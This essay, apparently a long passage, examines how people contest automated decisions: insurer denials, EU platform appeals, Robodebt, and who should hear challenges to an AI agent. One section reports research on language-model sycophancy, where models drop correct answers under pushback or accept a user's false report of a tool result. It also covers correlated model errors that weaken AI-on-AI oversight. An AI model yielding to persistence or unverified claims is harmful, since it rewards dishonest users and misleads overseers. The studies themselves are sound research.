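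The nursing figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which examined 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024. One contractor handled half of all the requests: naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict. It refused 14 per cent of requests, compared with 11 per cent where insurers decided for themselves, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals on appeal. That is a good reason to investigate naviHealth, but these figures don't separate refusals that began with software from those that began with a person. The investigators also said their data couldn't show which refusals were inappropriate, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Insurers' representatives responded that insurers check care after hospital because its cost and quality vary widely.

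Even a successful appeal does not undo all of the harm. A first refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. In the 2019 sample, a woman with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan that her doctor's original request had justified.

### Fifty million reversals in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can complain to a social media platform about its decision to remove a post or suspend an account. They can also take the dispute, usually free of charge, to an independent body certified by a national regulator. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30 per cent of them.

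Nobody can say exactly what share of decisions that is. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found that eight large platforms sent 630 million records to the EU's public database of moderation decisions in the second half of 2025. At that pace, the platforms would have made about 2.5 billion decisions in two years, and 165 million would be between 6 and 7 per cent of them. The true rate could be well below this, because the Commission's count also covers other platforms and some of the eight leave most of their decisions out of the database. YouTube, for example, reported 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database has 170,000.

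The platforms also recorded automation inconsistently. TikTok labelled most of its decisions as fully automated. X labelled almost none of its decisions as automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. So researchers can't use these records to find out whether appeals succeed more often against automated decisions than against human ones.

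The independent bodies see far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which 12,400 fell within its remit (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59 per cent of them. In another 7,378 cases the platform never sent the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Counting these defaults as reversals would raise the overturn rate to 88 per cent, even though the centre did not find errors in those decisions.

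Platforms withheld the content most often in disputes about suspended accounts, which are the closest to the shopper's. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in 35 per cent of those it reviewed. That rate is weak evidence about the rest, because a platform may find it easier to produce the evidence when its case is good.

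Winning may also change nothing, because the decisions of these bodies don't bind the platforms. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in nearly 90 per cent of cases TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had recommended. Meta's platforms did so in about 13 per cent. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors for a company that sells moderation software, so they all have an interest in the system growing.) For someone who has lost an account, *s* should be the chance of getting it back, which at Meta is much lower than the chance of winning.

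Meta's internal appeals may be missing errors too. *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the Commission's provisional view that Meta makes it hard for users to explain their objections or send evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, Meta's reviewers mostly review the same content its software has already assessed, and will miss errors that depend on facts only the user knows.

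### People who never appeal

Someone whose threat Facebook overlooks has no reason to appeal. Such mistakes can far outnumber the ones that people complain about. In figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, Facebook reported 96 per cent precision for its automated moderation, meaning that nearly everything the software flagged broke the rules. It reported 52 per cent recall, so the software missed about half of the content that broke them. YouTube reported 0.15 per cent recall for ordinary users' content, which is so low that YouTube may have measured something else.

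The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap by letting people who report a post dispute the platform's decision to leave it up. These disputes made up 39 per cent of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe accepted. Where the centre could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 63 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent of disputes over removed content. When a retailer pays a false refund claim, no third party disputes it. Other customers pay slightly higher prices as a result, but they don't know which refund to object to.

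Other people don't know that a decision has gone against them. A platform can show someone's posts to fewer people without telling her, and she may assume that her posts have become less interesting. Appeals Centre Europe began to accept disputes about this kind of restriction in March 2026. People can also know about a decision without knowing that it is wrong. One insurer in the 2019 sample refused a hand scan because the patient hadn't first had an x-ray. Few patients would know that Medicare had no such rule. The refusal was reversed on appeal, but other patients may have had the x-ray instead of appealing.

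The people with the least time, money or confidence appeal least, though the evidence for this is patchy. Medicare Advantage insurers report appeals as totals for each government contract, so nobody can tell from the totals whether poorer patients give up sooner. Property tax records give better evidence. In Cook County, owners of expensive houses appeal most. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) found that Black and Hispanic homeowners there were less likely than white ones to appeal and less likely to win when they did, and they got smaller reductions when they won. An appeals process can therefore correct errors overall and still widen the gap between groups.

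People are also more likely to appeal when a professional has money at stake. In government-run Medicare, people appealed 19.6 per cent of refusals for regular ambulance journeys in 2022 and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. For medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs and artificial limbs, they appealed only 1.5 per cent of refusals but won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. An ambulance company loses steady income when it loses a regular passenger, which may be why so many weak cases reach the reviewers. The equipment figures suggest that many people with good cases never appeal.

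Nursing home residents are probably among the people least able to contest a refusal. In June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers and their contractors refused 40 per cent of residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11 per cent of everyone else's. Residents already get some care where they live, so insurers may have had better grounds for refusing them. The HHS Office of Inspector General wants the government to find out whether they did.

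### How Robodebt survived its appeals

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The software compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When it found a discrepancy and the person didn't supply other evidence, it spread the annual income evenly over the year.

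Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The software spread her A$26,000 annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. She received a demand for repayment. To disprove the debt, she needed payslips that might be several years old.

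She could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government didn't stop averaging, and it didn't challenge his ruling at the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions. Rulings at Carney's level were private and didn't bind later cases, so the person who had appealed no longer owed the debt, but the software kept producing others.

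Much the same happened in the Federal Court in 2019. Madeleine Masterton sued over her debt, and the government reduced it to zero before the court could rule on the method. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, kept her case going, and that November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. By then the government had used the scheme to demand at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judge who later approved a settlement, and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

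Every cancelled debt would have counted as a corrected error in appeal statistics. The government's concessions also kept the method away from a court that could condemn it. A Medicare Advantage insurer that gives way before the independent reviewer sees the case gets the same protection, whether or not it intends to. So a high overturn rate is compatible with both a generous appeals process and an organisation that concedes many small cases to avoid losing an important one.

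### From one reversal to a repaired rule

A faulty rule usually produces at least one appeal. One health insurer's software picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist, treated the therapist as outside its network, and refused to pay a $108 bill. The insurer found the fault only when the auditors asked for the file, and it told them that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. If each of the 164 claimants had independently had just a 2 per cent chance of appealing, the probability of at least one appeal would have been

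1 − 0.98¹⁶⁴ ≈ 96 per cent.

With so many claims, at least one person will almost certainly appeal. The weak point is the organisation's response, because it may pay that person without checking whether the same fault affected other claims.

At another insurer in the audit, a clinic disputed a refusal to pay for a cancer patient's radiotherapy and sent a screenshot of the approval it already had. The insurer discovered that its system had misread the approval's dates, then paid the bill and corrected the system. The correction protects future claimants, but people the fault has already harmed get nothing unless the insurer also searches its old refusals. Australia eventually did this on a large scale in 2020, when the government began refunding debts based on income averaging, whether or not people had contested them.

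This search should be easier with an AI agent than it was with paper files, if the company keeps good logs. If the shopper's appeal reveals that the agent counts claims for recalled goods as signs of fraud, the retailer could find every account the agent closed partly for that reason, apply the corrected rule, and reopen the ones that come out differently. Most of the benefit would go to customers who never appealed, since on the earlier figures they make up four out of five of those wrongly refused.

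Some faults show only when someone compares many cases. Three civil society groups, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, have sent Appeals Centre Europe large batches of disputes about hate speech. It overturned the platforms' decisions in 68 per cent of the more than 1,000 cases where it reviewed the content. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84 per cent of its cases, most of them about posts in Slovak that the platforms' automatic filters had missed or that the platforms hadn't assessed at all. One such post could be an oversight, but many suggest that the filters are bad at Slovak. The centre rules only on individual disputes, so it passed examples to the Commission for a report on systemic risks. As far as the centre knows, the platforms have carried out only a handful of its decisions in these groups' cases.

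Clusters of appeals also reflect where the people who complain live. Belgium and Slovakia, home to two of the three groups, are among the five countries with the most disputes per head sent to the centre. Platforms may moderate no worse there than in Bulgaria or Portugal. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of posts in each language.

Under current rules in the United States, the regulator sees only a total for each Medicare Advantage contract, which combines treatments as different as nursing care and chemotherapy. The Inspector General wants the government to collect a record of each request, including the kind of treatment and the contractor that decided it. Officials have started a pilot with more detailed figures and expect to require them from all Medicare Advantage insurers from 2027. With records like these, a regulator could notice within months that one contractor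 loses 97 per cent of its appeals.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, would go further and have American courts check whether a government agency has properly audited its AI system. He argues that one evaluation can often cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight need not rise as fast as the number of decisions. He also wants a test for when updating a system amounts to changing the rule it applies, and so needs a formal process. Reviewing audits would suit errors like Robodebt's, where reviewing one debt at a time meant rediscovering the same flaw. It would help the shopper less if her only problem was that the courier filed the wrong weight, since an audit might well rate the system as a whole excellent.

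### When AI writes the appeal

AI can now do much of the work of appealing. Fight Health Insurance, a free tool by the software engineer Holden Karau, drafts an appeal from a patient's denial letter. DoNotPay began as a chatbot for contesting parking fines and later advertised itself as a "robot lawyer". In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay of never testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

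Such tools could help most where good cases go unheard, as seems to happen with medical equipment, but they also make it easier for people with bad cases to appeal. The retailer's careful reviewer receives 65 appeals for every 1,000 refusals and removes a net 11.5 errors. If AI raised the appeal rate from 20 to 60 per cent among wrongly refused customers and from 5 to 30 per cent among the rest, she would receive 330 appeals, correct 48 errors and create 27. The net gain would rise to 21, and wrong refusals left standing would fall from 84 to 52. At €10 a file, however, each net error removed would cost about €157 instead of €57.

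If AI made appealing so easy that 60 per cent of both groups did it, she would correct 48 errors and create 54. Whether someone appealed would no longer help separate good cases from bad, and she doesn't judge cases accurately enough to make up for that. Whether AI help improves accuracy therefore depends more on who it leads to appeal than on how many appeals it adds.

The form that discouraged Reddit users with weak cases could lose its value in the same way, since a language model can answer its questions in seconds. A tool that polishes every appeal also removes clues that reviewers may have relied on, such as a vague or inconsistent story. But some of those clues had nothing to do with honesty. A clumsy letter may come from someone writing in her third language, who gains more from the tool than a practised complainer does.

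Organisations could respond by asking for evidence that is harder to produce than a good letter. A recall notice works well because an honest customer can usually find it. In Australia, asking for old payslips worked badly because many people who had reported their income correctly no longer had them, and some of their former employers had closed. Asking for documents deters liars, but it also deters honest people who have moved house and thrown away old records.

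The makers of these tools may also notice patterns that their users can't. A patient sees one denial letter, while a service that drafts thousands of appeals might see the same unsupported x-ray rule in hundreds of them. The service could then report the rule to a regulator, as digiQ did with Slovak hate speech, instead of contesting it separately for each patient. It would need patients' permission to use their medical details, and a company that charges for each appeal would have a financial reason not to report the rule.

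## Who should hear the challenge: the agent, another model or a person

Once software can write an appeal in seconds, companies will be tempted to have software answer it. The retailer could send the shopper's objection back to the agent that refused her, to a second AI model, or to an employee. People tend to see the employee as fairer. Whether the employee is also more accurate depends on what kind of mistakes the agent makes and how much time the employee has for each case.

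### The agent that made the decision

Researchers call a language model's tendency to give way to its user "sycophancy". A common way to measure it is to ask a question with a known answer, dispute the model's reply, and ask again. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment by Laban and others in which asking "are you sure?" led ten models to change 46 per cent of their answers on average.

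Changing an answer helps only if the first one was wrong, so a model's overall rate of changing answers is a poor measure of how well it would hear appeals. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gives separate rates for right and wrong answers. When users pushed back, the two models switched 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of their correct answers to wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5 and 14.0 per cent of their wrong answers.

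A refund dispute is simpler than a quiz question, because giving way on a wrong refusal always puts it right. Suppose the retailer's agent gives way to any customer who objects with the same probability *g*, whether or not the refusal was correct. Of the 65 customers who appeal in the earlier example, 20 were wrongly refused and 45 rightly, so the net number of errors removed is

20*g* − 45*g* = −25*g*.

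The appeals do harm whatever the value of *g*. This is an extreme form of the lenient reviewer's problem, and customers can make it worse by repeating their objections. If each objection has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, a thief who objects five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, chance of a refund, compared with 20 per cent for an honest customer who objects once. Such an agent rewards persistence, which may be more common among practised cheats than among honest customers.

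Larger commercial models vary a great deal in how they respond to objections. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed conversations with and without the user's objection, to subtract the changes a model would have made anyway. Six of the models also answered arithmetic questions, where a change could be scored as right or wrong.

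On those questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the sum. It showed new working in 15 per cent of its replies when nobody objected, and in 70 to 91 per cent under four of the six polite objections. Between 85 and 94 per cent of the replies with new working ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched its answer without redoing the sum. When users stated the opposite view, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. As a retailer's reviewer, Sonnet 4.6 might have been useful, but Haiku 4.5 might have done more harm than good.

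### Insistence and evidence

Huang and Zhang also asked the models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories, then had the user disagree in various ways. The effect didn't grow steadily with how confident the user sounded, and insults moved the models less than polite challenges did. What the user said mattered more than the tone, but its effect varied by model. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the verdict. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points.

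Objections had much more effect when a model was already undecided. A contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where the model's verdicts varied between attempts than on stories where they were always the same. *Who Flips?* (2026), which challenged models with counterarguments written by themselves or by other models, found a similar pattern. Models that had initially expressed more uncertainty were more likely to change their answers. They changed 81 per cent of their answers to questions about moral disputes, compared with 38 per cent for school-level questions about government and politics.

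So the shopper is probably more likely to get the agent to change its answer on whether four claims amount to abuse than on what the parcel weighed. This might seem reasonable because the first question is more open and a good argument can persuade a person who is unsure, but these models often changed their answers without being given one.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared how four small models responded to insistence and to evidence. They either told the models that the user thought a different answer was right or gave them a reference note containing the relevant facts. Llama 3.1 abandoned 70.5 per cent of its correct answers under insistence alone and corrected 60.7 per cent of its wrong ones when given the evidence. Qwen3 abandoned only 17.1 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 53.7 per cent of its wrong ones.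 All four models made fewer corrections when the same facts were presented as the user's opinion, and Qwen3's correction rate fell to 40.0 per cent.

A customer may lie about her own claim, so there is a case for discounting what she says, but models don't reliably distinguish evidence from a description of evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four commercial models a wrong answer and varied its supposed source. The models adopted the answer more often when the prompt described a more reliable source. They were particularly likely to accept it as the result of a lookup tool they had called themselves, but most were nearly as likely to accept it when the user only reported that the tool had given that result. A thief who types that the courier's website lists his parcel as empty might therefore do almost as well as a customer whose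 parcel the courier really has listed as empty.

The retailer can guard against this by having its agent check the courier's record instead of relying on the customer's word. The models in these experiments mostly couldn't check a claim and had to decide how far to believe it, so the results may understate how well an agent with good tools could handle a factual dispute.

Making a model less likely to change its answer is not much of a solution, because it can also make the model harder to correct. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When the suggestion came from an apparently reliable source, the rates were 27 and 98 per cent. Half of the suggestions were correct, so although Opus 5 accepted fewer wrong suggestions, it was also much harder to correct.

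Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less responsive to reliable sources. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected its mistakes when shown the evidence fell by 54. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept valid corrections worked better, though the trade-off often remained across the four models tested.

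Shapira and colleagues think that sycophancy and accepting valid corrections depend partly on the same mechanisms inside a model. In each of two small models, they found 1,000 numerical weights, out of billions, that helped to produce sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts and reference works, while their other abilities hardly changed. Models also gave way about as often when told that only an independent grader would see their answer, which suggests that they weren't just trying to please the user.

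An agent that never changes a decision when challenged gives customers only the appearance of a say. By the calculation in the refund example, it is still better than an agent that gives in to every challenge, because it adds no new errors.

### The developers' own rules

In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to change their stance solely to agree with the user. Anthropic similarly warns against flattery in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Both companies want a model to reconsider when it gets a good reason and otherwise to hold its position politely. The experiments show that it is hard to train a model to do both.

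Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. The 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a magazine that instructs its agent never to address requests to cancel a subscription. The recommended reply says that the agent can't handle cancellations and refers the customer to the magazine's website or customer support. These rules about honest conversation offer some protection to a customer whose agent has no power to help her, but they aren't an appeals procedure.

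In the shopper's case, such rules would stop the agent from pretending that no other route existed, but they wouldn't require the retailer to create one. They also don't set how much evidence should be enough to reverse a refusal, which is a matter for the retailer's policy.

### A second model

A fresh model has an advantage over the agent because it has no earlier answer to defend. Huang and Zhang found that this can matter when they gave Sonnet 4.6 an answer with a full written derivation and then had the user dispute it. The derivation made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer, but when the derivation contained a planted mistake, the model was also less likely to abandon the wrong answer if the user simply challenged it. This effect didn't clearly reappear on new problems, so it may not be general. Still, an agent that rereads its own reasons for refusing the shopper could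 easily find them convincing.

That advantage can disappear if the second model sees the first one's decision. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four small models answered questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 15.6 per cent of the time when the peers disagreed among themselves, and 62.9 per cent of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent.

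Qu and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't quite even. The questions a model got wrong were probably harder for it, so it may have needed an explanation as well as the right answer, and the peers gave none. Unanimous wrong peers also affected the models very differently, raising Qwen's rate of harmful changes from 4 to 96 per cent but Gemma's only from 11 to 18 per cent. Asking models to reflect before giving a final answer made both helpful and harmful changes less likely. A retailer that uses a second model would do well to give it the evidence and the policy, but not the first agent's conclusion.

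Hiding the agent's conclusion from a second model doesn't make the two models independent, because they may make the same mistakes anyway. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made very similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges favour models that resemble them.

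Suppose the agent and the second model would each judge 90 per cent of the retailer's 1,000 refusals correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model would catch 90 of the agent's 100 wrong refusals. If it repeats half of the agent's mistakes, it would catch only 50, but it would also wrongly reverse only 50 correct refusals instead of 90. Among the 65 appeals, a second model with unrelated mistakes would correct 18 errors and create 4.5, a net gain of 13.5. One that repeats half of the agent's mistakes would correct 10 and create 2.5, a net gain of 7.5.

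The agent and a second model will both go wrong if they read the same bad file, such as one that lists the weight of somebody else's parcel. The second model helps the shopper only if it can see her recall notices or ask the courier for the record again.

The retailer chooses the second model, writes its instructions and can replace it if it grants too many refunds. The model may therefore be independent of the agent but not of the retailer, and independence from the retailer is what distrustful customers care about.

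### A person

People generally want a person to hear their challenge. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked participants to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and they thought human review with participation was the fairest arrangement.

In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest that people prefer human review because they want control over a decision to improve their chances of getting what they want, and they expect a person to be easier to influence than an algorithm. Consistent with this, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants also thought that talking to a reviewer would help the reviewer understand them.

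A reviewer who is easy to influence appeals to honest and dishonest customers alike, so customers' preference for a human reviewer is no evidence that people review decisions more accurately. The preference may also be out of date. Customers who have seen a chatbot change its answer after two complaints might conclude that it is easier to influence than a person. If Lyons and colleagues are right about why customers prefer human reviewers, these customers should start to prefer the agent.

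Human reviewers can defer to the machines they are checking. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice made their judgements worse, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. An employee who opens the shopper's file and first reads "refused: suspected abuse" is in that position. The retailer could ask her to record her own view of the evidence before she sees the agent's reasons, although she will know from the appeal what the agent decided.

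In the online experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants could get predictions from an algorithm or from another participant, and some could adjust the prediction they received. Being able to adjust it made people more willing to use the algorithm, but their final decisions were less accurate. They were less likely to step in when the recommendation was at its worst. A human reviewer who left the worst decisions alone and interfered with the others would do more harm than having no reviewer.

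But experts at work don't always defer. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a selective college randomly varied which of two conflicting algorithmic scores its admissions officers saw for an applicant. The choice of score made almost no difference to who got in. The officers read the whole application and treated the score as one item among many, whereas someone reviewing refunds may see little beyond what the agent collected. The experiment also can't show whether the officers were right to discount the scores, because there is no agreed right answer to whom a college should admit.

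Time is probably part of the difference. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine care. These were first decisions rather than appeals, but they show that requiring a person to sign each refusal doesn't ensure a careful review. Participants in the human-washing experiments found even a brief human check reassuring, so allowing more time would do little to make an insurer seem fairer. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be a way to deflect accountability.

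### When the agent is the better judge

A reviewer who is less accurate than the agent overall can still improve its decisions by hearing appeals, as long as she sees mainly the cases where it is weakest. The careful reviewer reverses 80 per cent of wrong refusals and upholds 90 per cent of right ones. If she judged all 1,000 of the retailer's refusals, she would get 89 per cent of them right, slightly fewer than the agent. But customers with good cases are more likely to appeal, so the agent is correct in only 45 of the 65 refusals that reach her, or 69 per cent. She decides an average of 56.5 of them correctly, or 87 per cent.

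The table compares several reviewers on the same 65 appeals. It adds a hurried employee, who is assumed to uphold 90 per cent of the wrong refusals and 98 per cent of the right ones.

| Who hears the 65 appeals | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always gives way | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Agent that never changes its mind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second model, unrelated mistakes | 18 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
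| Second model that repeats half the agent's mistakes | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Careful employee | 16 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Hurried employee | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The figures are invented, but they show that the choice between a person and a machine can matter less than which person or which machine is chosen. Customers would probably rate the two employees about equally fair, and both fairer than either second model. Yet the weaker second model achieves almost seven times as much as the hurried employee.

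### Whether AI should referee at all

Diakopoulos argues that AI systems "can't (and shouldn't) referee" challenges to their own decisions, because people may dispute the norms behind a decision as well as the facts. In his idealised account, the person affected learns of the decision, gets an explanation, considers whether to object and presents her case. The AI system may then justify the decision and argue against her, and someone has to resolve the dispute. If the AI system also does that, it is judging a dispute to which it is a party.

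His account of what an adjudicator needs strengthens the argument. Drawing on work by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, he says that an operator who adjudicates a challenge must have access to the reasons meant to justify the decision and the authority to act on them. He adds that courts, politicians and the press have different ways to compel an organisation to explain itself.

For factual disputes, "can't" seems too strong. An agent that can retrieve the correct parcel weight can settle whether the old one was wrong, and Sonnet 4.6's behaviour on arithmetic suggests that some models do check before they answer. The argument is more convincing about norms. If the shopper says that counting claims for recalled goods is unfair whatever the policy says, an agent instructed to apply the policy has no authority to agree with her. But a junior employee may have no more freedom than the agent. This part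 of the dispute needs somebody who can depart from the policy and has to answer for doing so, and most companies employ few such people.

The best reply to Diakopoulos is that human reviewers' time is scarce. A person who must hear every dispute will hear each one briefly or late. If AI-written appeals raise the number of disputes from 65 to 330 per 1,000 refusals, the cost of the careful reviewer rises from €650 to €3,300, and a retailer that won't pay that may hire the hurried one. A model could answer at once, and someone who needs the money for another pair of headphones may prefer a fairly good answer today to a better one next month.

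Many people are willing to let an algorithm decide. In a survey described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, participants learned whether a human or an algorithm would decide a matter and could then switch. They ended up choosing the algorithm 52.2 per cent of the time, and its performance influenced their choice. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article on consumers' preferences, argues that policy should treat high-stakes decisions differently from lesser ones. Sele and Chugunova's participants chose an algorithm over an equally accurate person 66 per cent of the time. But the participants in both studies were choosing who would make a decision, and someone who has already received an unfavourable decision from a machine may feel differently about asking a machine to review it.

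The reply is weakest on consistency. The models in Huang and Zhang's experiments gave different verdicts on the same story depending on how the user phrased an objection, especially in borderline cases. Two customers with the same facts could therefore get different results because one wrote "I think this is wrong" and the other wrote "are you sure?" Two employees may well treat identical appeals differently too, though one model with fixed instructions ought to be more consistent than they are. A model that reads only a standard summary of the evidence would avoid some of this problem, but it would ignore how the customer tells her story.

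The reply also works better if the model looks for errors instead of ruling on them. Suppose the second model that repeats half of the agent's mistakes rereads all 1,000 refusals. If its decisions were final, it would correct 50 errors and create 50, for no net gain. The two models would disagree about only 100 refusals, and half of those refusals would be wrong. If the careful employee read those 100 files, she would correct 40 errors and create 5. Her time would cost about €29 per net error removed, compared with €57 when she hears only appeals. Most of the benefit would go to customers who never complained.

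She might do less well on these files, since cases on which two models disagree are probably hard for people too. The search would also miss the 50 refusals that both models get wrong, including any where the customer has not yet sent the evidence. Those customers would still have to appeal, and someone other than the two models would have to read what they send.

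## What a person needs in order to contest an agent's decision

The shopper will send her recall notices only if she knows that the retailer's agent counted her earlier claims against her. To contest the refusal, she needs notice of the decision, grounds specific enough to dispute, a record of what the agent saw and did, enough time to act before the harm is permanent, and a reviewer who can change the result. A good case can fail if any one of these is missing, so small failure rates compound. If each requirement stopped 20 per cent of the wrongly refused customers who reached it, about 33 per cent (0.8⁵) would get through all five.

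### Notice of the decision

If an agent closes a person's account and the message she gets reads "we were unable to process your request", she can't tell from it that her account was closed or that software made the decision. She needs to know what made the decision because some of her legal rights depend on it. Knowing this also helps her guess what went wrong, since a clerk may have misread her email, while an agent may have relied on a bad record.

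*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. Each interviewee read an invented letter based on a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed, to detect illegal holiday rentals. In the letter, the city said it had found that the person's home was illegally rented and issued a first warning. The letter mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave the person six weeks to object by phone. It also disclosed that officials used an AI system, and gave a case number for looking up details in a public register.

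Even this letter didn't make clear how much the AI had decided. In Amsterdam's design, the software estimated the probability of fraud, and an official then investigated. Someone who knew only that the city used AI might use her phone call to dispute the software's estimate when the official's visit had decided her case.

A refund agent could give better notice in a few lines. It could list the refusal and the closure separately and state what made each decision, when it takes effect, how to object, and the deadline for objecting.

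### Grounds specific enough to dispute

The interviewees also saw an explanation of why the software had flagged their home. It listed facts with a score beside each, such as +3.87 for the street and +0.63 for the floor area. One interviewee complained, "Don't give me these numbers," and wanted to know what they had done wrong.

All 21 interviewees first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, because the reason would determine what to do next. Someone who had broken the rules would accept the warning, and someone with a licence could send it in. Someone who had never rented out their home would have to prove that they hadn't. Some interviewees started to question the system itself, but only in this last situation.

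Besides the reason for the decision, people wanted information they knew how to use. Those who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked. People with more technical knowledge wanted to check its data for bias and breaches of privacy, and those who had worked on fairness in AI were also willing to question how the city had built the model. The sample was small and well educated, and nobody faced a real penalty, so these patterns may not hold elsewhere. But they suggest that a company should give the concrete reason first and offer technical details to those who want them.

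For the shopper, a concrete reason would include the rule about claims, the four claims the agent counted, and the weight the courier recorded for her parcel. She could then point to the recalls or ask whose parcel it was.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

A person can have something to dispute without being able to show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues treat contestability as the ability to find evidence that, by the decision-maker's own standards, should overturn a wrong decision. This is more demanding than Huang and Grote's definition, which requires only enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would meet their standard.

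The simplest ground for contesting a decision is an incorrect input. A lender's file might contain a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. Or a retailer's agent might refuse to pay a shopper after using the weight of another customer's parcel. If the shopper proves the right weight, and the retailer's own model would have paid her based on it, the retailer can't defend the refusal without doubting its model.

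Another kind is "overruling evidence", which concerns facts the system never considered. A student accused of cheating might present early drafts and the document's version history. The shopper's recall notices are also of this kind, because the agent counted her claims correctly but didn't account for why she had made them.

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that an ideal decision-maker makes no more wrong decisions, on average, when it considers extra evidence. But this is guaranteed for the number of errors only when the threshold for deciding is one half. The retailer pays when the probability that a claim is genuine exceeds 0.7. Suppose 100 customers each have a probability of 0.75. The retailer pays them all, and 25 of the payments are wrong. New evidence then divides the customers into 60 at 0.65 and 40 at 0.9. The retailer now refuses the 60, including 39 who are honest, and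 pays the 40, including four who are not, so its errors rise from 25 to 43.

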